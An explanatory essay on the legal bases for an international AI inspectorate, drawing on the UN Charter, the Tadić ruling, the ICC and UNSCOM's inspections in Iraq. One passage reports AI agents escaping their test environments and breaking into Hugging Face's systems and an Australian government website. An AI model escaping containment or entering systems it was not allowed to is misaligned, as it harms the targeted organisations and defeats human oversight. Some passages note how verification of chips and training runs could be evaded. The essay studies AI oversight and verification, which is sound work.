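# Security Council bodies and treaty agencies as legal foundations for AI oversight

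## How an international inspectorate comes into being

An international inspectorate is a body whose staff visit sites inside a state to check whether that state is following a rule. Inspectorates exist for nuclear materials and chemical weapons, but as of December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI development. Governments that wanted such a body would first need a legal foundation, meaning the instrument that creates the body and gives it its powers.

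Three kinds of instrument could create an international AI inspectorate. The UN Security Council, the fifteen-state organ responsible for international peace and security, could pass a resolution, as it did in 1991 to create UNSCOM, the commission that oversaw Iraq's disarmament. States could instead negotiate a treaty, as they did to found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The third option is a resolution of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, or of the Human Rights Council, a smaller body that the Assembly set up in 2006. Each instrument applies to different states and lets different governments block the work. How much that matters depends on what the inspectors would have to do.

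### What inspectors of AI would check

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends on large clusters of specialized chips, and most proposals for checking on it begin with those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three checks that an agreement might call for: where the chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run (the computation that produces a model), and whether a model's evaluation results are genuine.

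For the first check, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology. Inspectors could also estimate each chip's location remotely by measuring how long it takes to answer signals from servers around the world, but an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many buildings.

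The second check is largely bookkeeping. Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours over thirty days. If the operator's log accurately accounts for 7 million of them, the verifier need only check whether a forbidden training run would fit into the remaining 200,000. To test the log's accuracy, the verifier reruns a sample of the recorded jobs on computers that both sides trust. Rival states do not yet have such computers. A cheat could also split a run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres as well.

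Evaluations raise two other problems. The verifier must know that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses, and neither side wants to reveal its secrets to the other. Secure hardware could help with both, but it would not improve the tests themselves. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 digest of the same work, which its governance team wrote, concedes that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

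*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem differently, into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. A verifier checks that operators' accounts of declared uses are true, and looks for undeclared uses by searching for unexplained activity in known data centres and for data centres that nobody has reported. The paper describes six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached from outside, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A cheating state could probably evade the chip features and the devices until engineers develop them much further. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work.

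This is why most schemes include visits to data centres. As Scher and Thiergart argue, physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, and even the external devices need somebody to install them and guard them against tampering. Inspectors can do part of the work remotely, using satellite images and intelligence, but they have to enter the data centres to do the rest, and the law determines whether a state must admit them.

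### What the UN Charter allows

Both UN routes rest on the United Nations Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty. Article 7(2) provides in general terms for subsidiary organs, which are bodies that a UN organ creates by its own resolution and can change or abolish in the same way. Article 29 lets the Security Council create them, and Article 22 lets the General Assembly do the same. The United Nations' *Subsidiary Organs* lists those of the Security Council, which include sanctions committees, criminal tribunals and peacekeeping operations.

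Creating an inspectorate does not by itself oblige any state to admit its inspectors. But UN members have agreed, under Article 25 of the Charter, to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Chapter VII sets out when the Council may impose measures on a state that objects. Under Article 39, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then decide on measures short of armed force under Article 41. The examples in that article include cutting off trade and communications and breaking diplomatic relations, but not inspection or the creation of a new body. Whether the Council may go beyond these examples was still open to argument in the 1990s, when an international tribunal had to rule on it.

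Two other articles remove defences that a reluctant government might raise. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, which a government could well argue include a data centre on its own soil, but the article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 103 puts duties under the Charter above duties under any other international agreement, so a state could not cite a treaty promise to protect a trading partner's commercial secrets as grounds for refusing an inspection that the Council had ordered.

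All of this depends on the Council adopting the resolution. Article 27(3) requires nine votes out of fifteen on any non-procedural matter, with the agreement of the permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A negative vote by any one of them is a veto, which defeats the resolution even if the other fourteen states support it. According to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, a permanent member that does not fully agree with a text can abstain and let it pass. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's practice, counts some forty-three substantive decisions adopted this way between September 1959 and August 1966. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but it has no such rule for Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto a binding measure aimed at itself.

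The Council might avoid a veto by treating the creation of an inspectorate as a procedural decision. Such decisions also need nine votes, but no permanent member can veto them. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended that the Council treat the creation of subsidiary organs as procedural, but Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) notes that governments continued to disagree about this. In September 1959 France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a sub-committee of four states to look into the situation in Laos. The Soviet Union asked for a vote on whether the proposal was procedural and lost by 10 to 1 in the Council, which then had eleven members. The Council then adopted the resolution by the same margin.

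Supporters of the sub-committee cited Article 29 and argued that a committee made up of Council members affected nobody else. The Soviet Union relied on a statement on voting from the 1945 San Francisco conference, under which opening an investigation requires the permanent members' unanimity. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode records that the Soviet representative called the resolution illegal and not binding.

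The Laos sub-committee is a weak precedent for an AI inspectorate. It could hear statements, receive documents and make inquiries, but the resolution did not require any state to admit it. Security Council Report's examples of matters the Council has come to accept as procedural, such as agendas, meetings and invitations, also do not include new subsidiary organs. A resolution that compelled a state to open its data centres would be a decision under Chapter VII, which is subject to the veto.

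No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Under Article 18, important questions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly can create a body, as it did with its scientific panel on AI, and can fund one because Article 17 gives it control of the UN budget. Articles 10 to 14 let it discuss, study and recommend, but it cannot order a state to receive inspectors. On peace and security, it must refer questions that call for action to the Security Council, and it may not make recommendations about a dispute or situation that the Council is handling unless the Council asks. Inspectors working for the Assembly would therefore go only where a government invited them. The same applies to inspectors working for the Human Rights Council, because the Assembly created that body and could not give it powers the Assembly itself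 lacks.

### Treaty agencies

A treaty agency is an organization that states create by treaty, with its own members, budget and governing bodies. No UN organ has to approve it, and none can dissolve it by resolution. It has authority only over states that have accepted that authority, and only to the extent that they have accepted it.

The IAEA began work in 1957. Its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, took effect once eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so no single one of those five could hold it up. The agency applies safeguards, its name for checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons, to projects it supports and to other activities where states ask for them. Joining the agency therefore does not in itself open all of a state's nuclear sites to inspectors. Most states have asked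 for safeguards because a separate agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires them to. Where safeguards apply, the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" so far as their task needs it. A Board of Governors decides most questions by simple majority. The Board must report any violation it finds to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and it can cut off the agency's help, but it cannot force the state to comply. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, more than the 181 members that ABC 17 News listed that December. The agency made over 3,000 checks in the field in 2024, according to a summary on its website.

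The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, both bans chemical weapons and establishes the inspectorate, the OPCW. Under *Article VIII*, every state that joins the convention automatically becomes a member of the organization. Substantive decisions by its 41-state Executive Council need the votes of two-thirds of all council members, or 28 states, and none has a veto. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), any member of the convention that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, which can begin within twelve hours of notification and which the suspected state cannot refuse. Under the convention, the organization must use the least intrusive verification that will work and must protect confidential information. In especially grave and urgent cases, the Executive Council refers the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security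 Council.

### Authority, access and exposure to the veto

Debates about international oversight often conflate whom a body can bind, what its inspectors may see, and who can stop it. These questions can have quite different answers for the same body.

An inspectorate's legal basis determines which states it can bind. A Security Council decision under Chapter VII can bind every UN member, including those that voted against it or had no vote. A treaty binds only the states that join and remain in it. A General Assembly resolution can create a body but does not oblige any state to cooperate with it.

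Wide authority over states does not guarantee access, which is what inspectors are allowed to see. The Security Council could order every government to report on its AI chips without sending anyone to check. The IAEA's right to see "all places and data" is far deeper, but it rests on agreements that states chose to sign. For AI, access might mean walking through a data centre and reading its chip logs, or it might extend to the model's code and training data. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper restraint could compromise sensitive information, so governments are likely to argue over access even after they have agreed to inspections.

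A permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto when an inspectorate is created, when its mandate needs changing or renewing, and when it reports that a state has broken the rules. A treaty agency avoids the veto at the first two stages but not entirely at the third, because the IAEA and the OPCW both take serious cases to the Council. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA can only supply information, and that the Council must decide whether to impose sanctions or authorize force. A permanent member can veto either measure.

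A state that refuses to join a treaty keeps the agency out of its own territory but not out of other countries, whereas a veto of a Security Council resolution prevents the proposed body from being created at all. This difference may matter less for AI than it did for chemicals. If a few countries hold most of the frontier chips and one of them declines to join, the agency could have sound legal powers over all its members and still miss much of what it was set up to monitor.

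## Whether the Security Council may create such a body: the Tadić ruling and the war crimes tribunals

The leading ruling on whether the Security Council may go beyond the examples in Article 41 came from the case against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first person to stand trial at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The Council had created the tribunal under Chapter VII in May 1993, during the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Tadić's lawyers argued that the Council had no right to do so.

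The trial judges declined to rule on that argument. Five appeal judges ruled on it on 2 October 1995, in ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). An AI inspectorate would raise the same basic question of whether the Council may create a kind of body that the Charter does not list.

### The defence's objections

Tadić's lawyers argued that only a treaty or an amendment to the Charter could have created the tribunal. They said that nobody had foreseen such a court before 1993 and that the General Assembly had taken no part in creating it. They also argued that the Council, as a political body, could neither set up an independent court nor make individuals criminally liable. In their view, the Council had been selective, creating no courts for other wars in which similar crimes may have occurred. They added that the tribunal had evidently not brought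 peace, since the fighting had continued.

A government that did not want AI inspectors could adapt most of this list, arguing that it had never agreed to inspection, that the Council was singling it out, and that inspections would make nobody safer.

### How the judges answered

The appeal judges first had to decide whether they could consider the matter. The prosecutor argued that the Council had created the tribunal to try war crimes, not to supervise the Council, and that the dispute was political anyway. The judges agreed that they had no general power to review the Council's actions. But any court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction over the case before it, and a court set up unlawfully has none. The judges could therefore examine the Council's decision, but only to determine whether the tribunal had jurisdiction.

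The appeal judges found support in two earlier opinions of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ said it had no power to review the decisions of UN organs, but it still considered objections to their resolutions because its own answer depended on whether those resolutions were valid. In 1962 it had held that a legal question is still a legal question even if it has political significance. The appeal judges conceded that the wider the Council's discretion, the less there is for a court to review.

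The judges took a middle position on the Council's powers in general. Because a treaty, the UN Charter, created the UN, the Council has only the powers that treaty gives it, however broad. The judges wrote that these are "specific powers", not "absolute fiat", and that the Council must act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles.

A "threat to the peace" is one of the findings under Article 39 that allow the Council to take binding measures. The judges called it more of a political concept than a legal one, but said the Council's discretion still has limits. They did not say where those limits lie because the case did not require it. There was a war in the former Yugoslavia, and even if it was purely a civil war, the Council had already treated civil wars in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as threats to the peace, which UN members had generally accepted. Tadić's lawyers had also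 dropped their objection to the Council's finding by the time of the appeal.

The defence in Tadić objected to the measure itself, the creation of the tribunal. The Council had cited Chapter VII without naming an article, so the judges had to decide which one applied. They ruled out Article 42, which covers military force, and Article 40, which covers temporary measures to stop a situation getting worse. That left Article 41. The defence pointed out that the examples in Article 41 are all economic and political measures for states to carry out. The judges replied that these are just examples, and that Article 41 requires only that a measure not involve armed force.

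The judges also reasoned that if the Council may order states to carry out a measure, it must be able to carry one out through its own organs when it has the resources. They described action by states as a "second best". This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for an inspectorate, which would also be a UN body doing the work itself.

The judges rejected the objection that the Council could not give a court judicial powers that the Council itself did not have. They said this misunderstood the Council's action, because the Council had created the court as a means of performing its own function of maintaining peace and had not handed over any of its functions. The General Assembly had done something similar in 1956, when it set up a UN force in the Middle East without having military powers of its own. It had also created a tribunal for disputes with UN staff, and the ICJ had upheld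 its right to do so in 1954.

The judges also rejected the argument that the tribunal was unlawful because it had failed to bring peace. Choosing a measure involves a political judgment about a complicated situation, and the judges said the measure's legality does not depend on whether it later works.

The last objection rested on human rights law, which entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a court "established by law". Within a country, this can mean that parliament must create the courts, so that the government cannot set one up for its own purposes. The appeal judges held that this meaning could not apply to the UN, which has no parliament. They thought it more sensible to ask whether a competent body had set up the court by the proper procedure, and whether the court guaranteed a fair trial. The Yugoslavia tribunal met both conditions, partly because its statute repeats the fair-trial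 guarantees of the main human rights covenant almost word for word.

Inspectors do not conduct trials, so this test would not apply to them directly. But it suggests that a Council-created inspectorate would be easier to defend if its rules protected the people and companies under inspection, for example by letting them contest a finding before the Council acted on it.

### A court ruling on its own creation

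One obvious reason to discount this ruling is that the judges were deciding whether their own court should exist. If they had agreed with Tadić, they would have had to release him and could hardly have tried anyone else. No outside court confirmed their conclusion, and a ruling by one tribunal does not bind other courts or governments. A law-report summary, *Chapter VII. Decisions and Advisory Opinions of International Tribunals*, records that Judge Li dissented from the claim that the tribunal could examine its own legality, although all five judges agreed that the Council had been entitled to create it.

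One defence of the tribunal ruling on its own legality is that Tadić would otherwise have been tried by a court whose legality no judge had examined. A better defence is that the conclusion has support beyond the judges' own word. As the ICTY decision notes, the General Assembly elected the tribunal's judges, approved its budget and repeatedly endorsed its work. Germany surrendered a suspect to it, and the Council had meanwhile created a similar tribunal for Rwanda.

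This makes the ruling good evidence that the Council may create a war crimes tribunal. The judges' reasoning also applies to an AI inspectorate, but the ruling is weaker evidence there because states have not yet elected anyone to such a body, paid for it or cooperated with it, as they did with the tribunals.

### The tribunals and the International Criminal Court

Criminal justice allows an unusually direct comparison of the two legal foundations. The Council created the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals by resolution, and a few years later states created the International Criminal Court (ICC) through a treaty, the Rome Statute.

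| | Yugoslavia tribunal | Rwanda tribunal | International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Resolution 827, 25 May 1993 | Resolution 955, 8 November 1994 | Rome Statute, adopted 17 July 1998, in force 1 July 2002 |
| Vote | 15 to 0 | 13 to 1, with 1 abstention | 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions |
| Who must cooperate | All UN members | All UN members | Member states; others only by agreement or on the Council's order |
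| Reach | Crimes in the former Yugoslavia since 1991 | Crimes in Rwanda, and by Rwandans in neighbouring states, in 1994 | Crimes by members' nationals or on members' territory; elsewhere if the state consents or the Council refers the case |
| End | Closed December 2017 | Closed December 2015 | No end date |

Rwanda, which held an elected seat on the Council that year, cast the only vote against the Rwanda tribunal. Its new government had asked for a tribunal but objected to the terms, including the absence of a death penalty. China abstained. Rwanda had no veto, so the resolution passed and was binding on it. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed a tribunal for its own territory.

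Every UN member had a legal duty to cooperate with the Yugoslav tribunal, because the appeal judges held that Chapter VII measures bind other members as well as the state they target. Yet Serbia did not arrest the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, both indicted in 1995, until 2008 and 2011 respectively. An AI inspectorate with the same legal authority could face similar delays. They would matter more for inspections because a developer could finish a training run and delete the records within months, while a suspect can still stand trial after thirteen years.

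Unlike the tribunals, the ICC was created by treaty, so the Council cannot close it. But China, Russia and the United States have never joined. The court can still prosecute their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory, though it cannot require their governments to help. Similarly, if the United States did not join a treaty creating an AI agency, the agency could inspect an American company's data centre in a member state but would have no right to enter the company's data centres in the United States.

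The Council can also extend the reach of a treaty body. The Rome Statute lets it refer a situation in a non-member state to the ICC, as it did for Darfur, in Sudan, in 2005 and for Libya in 2011. Any permanent member can veto a referral, as Russia and China did in 2014 when France proposed one for Syria.

The Council meant both tribunals to be temporary, and each dealt with one set of events. As the trials came to an end, the Council moved the remaining work to a smaller successor and let the tribunals close. Most proposals for AI oversight call for a body that would be permanent, like the ICC, and would monitor a continuing activity in many countries. That difference makes it harder to apply the Tadić ruling to AI.

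### Whether frontier AI is a threat to the peace

The Charter does not mention AI, but that is not in itself an obstacle. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the Charter as technology-neutral, because its rules on peace and security depend on effects rather than the means that cause them. It also considers findings under Article 39 fundamentally political, which gives the Council considerable latitude, and notes that the Council has already gone beyond armed conflict. In 2014 the Council found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it was more cautious about COVID-19, calling it only "likely to endanger" the maintenance of peace, a phrase from Chapter VI rather than Chapter VII.

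Ebola is a helpful but limited precedent for AI because the Council's finding concerned a particular outbreak that was already killing people in identifiable countries. The Council did not declare viruses, or the laboratories that study them, a general threat. The closest equivalent for AI would be a finding about a specific event, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control or a government refusing to shut down a dangerous system.

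The Council might consider two recent incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions over five days, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The second case at least crossed a border and involved a government. But neither did harm close to the scale of a war or an epidemic, and they would be a very weak basis for binding measures.

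France came close to arguing that the Council could find frontier AI in general to be a threat to the peace when, on 23 September 2026, it convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On that reasoning, the technology falls within the Council's responsibilities before anyone has used it for an attack. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres gave the Council other grounds, including AI-enabled targeting in war and the possible use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

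The Council has made a general finding before, treating the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat wherever it occurs, although governments dispute whether it may make rules for all states in this way. AI is a harder case because most of its uses are lawful and harmless. The Council would need to say which systems it meant, perhaps by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do.

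Neither France's argument nor the Secretary-General's speech is a finding under Article 39, which only the Council can make. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) reported that Council members had not agreed even on the Council's general role in addressing AI threats. A year later, the New York University study *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* still called thinking about AI and Article 39 "underdeveloped".

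A finding about one country's AI programme is easier to defend in law than a general finding, but it would justify inspectors only for that country. A worldwide inspectorate would need the general finding.

### Whether the ruling covers a permanent inspectorate

Much of the Tadić reasoning applies well to an inspection body. Visiting data centres and reading their logs does not involve armed force, so it meets the one condition that the judges found in Article 41. The objection that the Council cannot give a body powers it lacks itself is weaker here than it was for the tribunal, because the Council is not a court but can, under Article 34 of the Charter, investigate disputes and situations that might lead to international friction.

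The appeal judges in Tadić had no reason to consider whether the Council may create a body without an end date. The Council had justified the Yugoslavia tribunal by the "particular circumstances" of that region and by the contribution the tribunal would make to restoring peace there, and the judges upheld it on that basis. In 2006 the tribunal's appeal judges used stronger language, saying that the Council had acted "as a legislator" when it founded the tribunal, according to IRMCT's *Functions and powers*, a database of the tribunals' case law. But the statute the Council enacted was for one court dealing with one region.

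The inspections the Council imposed on Iraq in 1991, after the Gulf War, had already raised the problem of duration. Marauhn (1992), in *The Implementation of Disarmament and Arms Control Obligations Imposed upon Iraq*, accepted that the Council could order Iraq to give up existing weapons. The ICJ had held in 1986 that no general rule of international law limits a state's armaments without its consent. Marauhn thought the Council could still find particular weapons a threat in particular circumstances, and Iraq had just invaded Kuwait. He was less comfortable with the ban on future weapons and the accompanying monitoring, neither of which had an end date. He wrote that these measures went far beyond the immediate situation and were "not easily subsumed" under Article 39.

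Marauhn noted that the Council had tried to deal with this by linking Iraq's duties to wider goals, including a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. If that goal was never met, Iraq might in time no longer be bound. He also held that the measures had to be proportionate, and that disarming Iraq completely without regard to its legitimate security needs would have gone too far.

These doubts would be stronger for AI. Iraq had attacked a neighbour, whereas most states that host frontier developers would have broken no law by building data centres. A resolution that restricted one country's training runs but not its rivals' would be especially hard to call proportionate. Inspection alone, under the same rules for every state, would be easier to justify because it takes nothing away from a state that complies.

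Other authorities favour a broad reading of the Council's powers. The ICJ presumes that the UN acts within its powers when it does something appropriate to one of its stated purposes. The American lawyer Oscar Schachter, whom Marauhn quotes, thought that Chapter VII allowed almost any action reasonably related to continued peace in the Gulf. If that is right, a standing AI inspectorate could be lawful as long as the Council could plausibly connect it to keeping the peace.

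The Council could avoid much of the argument by giving the inspectorate a mandate that expires unless renewed, and by finding at each renewal that the threat persists. That would answer the legal objection, but any permanent member could then end the inspections by vetoing a renewal.

### Who could review the Council's decision

The tribunal could hear Tadić's challenge to its legality because it was a court. An inspectorate has no judges, and its officials have no authority to rule on a legal objection raised when they arrive at a data centre. A government that thought the Council had exceeded its powers would have to take its objection to another forum, and few would be available.

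The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for a non-binding advisory opinion. A state could also sue another state at the ICJ and raise the point there, if the court had jurisdiction over their dispute. Libya tried something like this in 1992, after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United Kingdom and the United States were demanding that Libya surrender two suspects, and Libya relied on an aviation treaty that it said let it try them itself. Days after the hearings, the Council imposed sanctions under Chapter VII. The ICJ then refused Libya interim protection, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty. The court did not decide whether the Council had acted lawfully, and the parties later dropped the case.

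Companies may have better prospects than governments. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a Council sanctions list, because he had had no fair chance to answer the accusations. The court ruled only on the European law, not on the Council resolution it put into effect. An AI developer could similarly challenge any national or European law that required it to admit UN inspectors. If it won, the state would still have a duty under the Charter to let the inspectors in, but might no longer have a lawful way to make the company admit them.

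## Inspection imposed on a defeated state: UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1998

Imposed inspection is inspection that a state must accept under a binding order. The Security Council's main experience of it comes from Iraq, where the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked from 1991 to 1998. Iraq argued that part of the scheme was unlawful, but no court ruled on this. How much the inspectors saw depended mostly on how hard the Council's members were willing to press Iraq, which changed over the seven years.

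### The terms of the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo within days. After a US-led coalition drove out the Iraqi army, the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in Resolution 687, on 3 April 1991. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The ceasefire would begin only when Iraq officially accepted the terms, which it did three days later. The Council recorded Iraq's acceptance as "irrevocable and without qualifying conditions".

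Coalition troops were still in Iraq at the time, so Iraq's consent was very limited. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's last deputy chairman, calls the arrangement coercive disarmament rather than arms control in *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*. He also points out that Iraq had agreed to a ceasefire, not a peace treaty. If Iraq broke the terms, fighting could resume, as it sometimes did.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) banned Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. It also banned nuclear weapons, but the Council assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA, with UNSCOM's help. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it had and where. UNSCOM would then inspect the declared sites and any others it designated, and would destroy the banned items or supervise Iraq's destruction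 of them. Afterwards, monitors would check that Iraq did not restart its weapons programmes, and the Council set no end date for this monitoring.

The right to designate sites was probably the most important of these powers. Inspectors limited to declared sites can catch false statements about those sites, but they cannot find a factory the state left off its list.

The embargo was meant to give Iraq a reason to cooperate. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Iraq would gain nothing under that paragraph by completing only most of them. UNSCOM could report that Iraq had complied, but only the Council could lift the ban, so any permanent member could keep it in place by withholding agreement.

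### Why UNSCOM still needed an agreement with Iraq

Resolution 687 obliged Iraq to accept inspectors but left open much of how they would work, such as whether they needed visas or could fly samples out of the country. The UN therefore negotiated an exchange of letters with Iraq's foreign minister, which took effect in May 1991. The UN's own history of UNSCOM describes the letters as establishing the "detailed modalities and legal basis" for inspections. Even though Iraq had just lost a war, the talks were long and sometimes difficult, according to Marauhn.

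The letters gave the inspectors broad rights. They could enter and leave Iraq without delay, travel inside it without notice, and go into any site above or below ground. They could copy records, interview people, install monitoring equipment, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad for analysis. Iraq also had to house the commission free of charge, keep its staff safe and respect the legal immunities of UN experts.

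An AI inspectorate would need a similar agreement. An order to admit inspectors to a data centre would not settle whether they could copy its logs, bring in their own computers to rerun recorded jobs, or take the results out of the country. The Council could settle these points in its resolution or leave them to talks with the host government. A government with more bargaining power than Iraq had in 1991 would probably get narrower terms.

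### How the Council widened access

Iraq began obstructing the inspectors within weeks of their arrival. In late June 1991 a team tried to intercept vehicles carrying equipment from Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them back. The Council responded on 15 August with Resolution 707. It condemned Iraq for a material breach of Resolution 687, demanded a full account of all its banned programmes, and required Iraq to let inspectors use their own planes and helicopters throughout the country.

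Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters. Later in September, IAEA inspectors found many documents on Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon and refused to hand them all over to Iraqi officials. The officials would not let the team leave with the documents, and it spent four days in a car park. The officials gave way after the Council's president threatened enforcement action, according to the United Nations' chronology of the inspections.

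On 11 October 1991 the Council, acting under Chapter VII, approved the plans for long-term monitoring in Resolution 715, which made them binding on Iraq from that day. They covered civilian sites as well as military ones, because a pesticide plant or a vaccine laboratory can also make weapons. Iraq had to report regularly on every such site, and inspectors could visit any of them at any time without notice. Iraq called the plans unlawful, and in March 1992 UNSCOM reported that it could not begin the monitoring programme, legally or in practice, while Iraq refused to cooperate. Iraq did not accept the plans until 26 November 1993, so they had little effect for two years.

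Resolution 715 is the part of the Iraqi scheme closest to AI oversight, since a data centre is also a lawful facility that somebody could misuse. In March 1996 the Council voted unanimously to extend the monitoring beyond Iraq's borders with Resolution 1051, which required every state to report any sale to Iraq of goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Inspectors could then find the goods at their destination, tag them and add them to the site's monitoring plan. A similar duty on countries that export AI chips would help inspectors locate the chips, and it would fit Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking them through the supply chain.

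### What the inspectors found and destroyed

UNSCOM sent out its first chemical weapons team on 9 June 1991, and by the end of 1998 it had run more than 250 inspection missions. The first team sent to destroy chemical weapons worked in February and March 1992. According to Marauhn, it destroyed about 2.5 tons of the nerve agent sarin and 463 rockets, which it destroyed in place because they were too unstable to move. In total, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

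Iraq secretly destroyed a large part of its arsenal itself. In March 1992 it admitted that it had destroyed more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles that it had never declared. These figures come from the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999 and took over its files. The secret destruction broke Resolution 687, which required international supervision, and left inspectors to work out from wreckage, documents and interviews whether the weapons were really gone.

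Iraq's accounts often turned out to be false. When it told UNSCOM where and when it had destroyed its missile launchers, the inspectors checked aerial photographs from those dates and saw no destruction at the sites. Iraq then gave October 1991 as the real date. Until August 1997, Iraq coached the people UNSCOM interviewed to support the false story, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Iraq also declared in 1991 that it had done only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. After UNSCOM found evidence of a larger effort, Iraq declared in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005).

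The biological weapons programme took longest to uncover. In April 1991 Iraq said it had none, and that August it admitted only to defensive research. UNSCOM had no complete declaration to check, so it added up what Iraq had imported and produced and compared the total with what Iraq could show it had used or destroyed. According to an article in The Conversation, this was a new approach that let inspectors work out what they still had to find. On 1 July 1995 Iraq conceded that it had run an offensive programme but denied putting any agents into weapons.

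Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel, who had run all Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons after all. It also handed over a large collection of documents from a chicken farm and blamed the general for hiding them. In May and June 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons factory.

The inspectors deserve more credit for this than they sometimes get, because Iraq made its first major admission before the general defected. But Iraq had hidden the programme for four years from inspectors with almost unlimited legal rights, and the fuller account came only after the defection, which nobody could have planned.

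### The struggle over access

In July 1992 UNSCOM had reliable information that Iraq's Ministry of Agriculture held archives on banned weapons, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for more than three weeks. The Council's president called this a material breach. When the inspectors eventually got in, they found signs that somebody had removed material while they waited. At a data centre, a delay of a few hours might be enough for someone to delete the logs.

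Military force sometimes restored inspectors' access. In January 1993 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM fly its own aircraft into the country, and the Council twice warned of serious consequences. France, the United Kingdom and the United States then bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq told UNSCOM that flights could resume. Iraq had also been making incursions into the demilitarized zone on its border with Kuwait, so the raids are an imperfect test of whether force gets inspectors in.

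By 1996 the Council's demands were having less effect. In March Iraq kept inspectors out of five sites for up to seventeen hours. In June the Council demanded immediate access in Resolution 1060, and Iraq turned away another team the next day. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, then agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq considered sensitive. In September 1997 inspectors waiting to enter one of these sites filmed people moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a river.

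That autumn Iraq stopped inspectors from entering what it called presidential sites, and in November it expelled UNSCOM's American staff. They returned after Russia negotiated an agreement, but the presidential sites stayed closed. In February 1998 Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and signed a memorandum of understanding covering eight of them. Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access, which it had already been obliged to give for almost seven years. In return, the UN agreed to respect Iraq's concerns about its security, sovereignty and dignity, and to have a special group with its own head carry out the visits.

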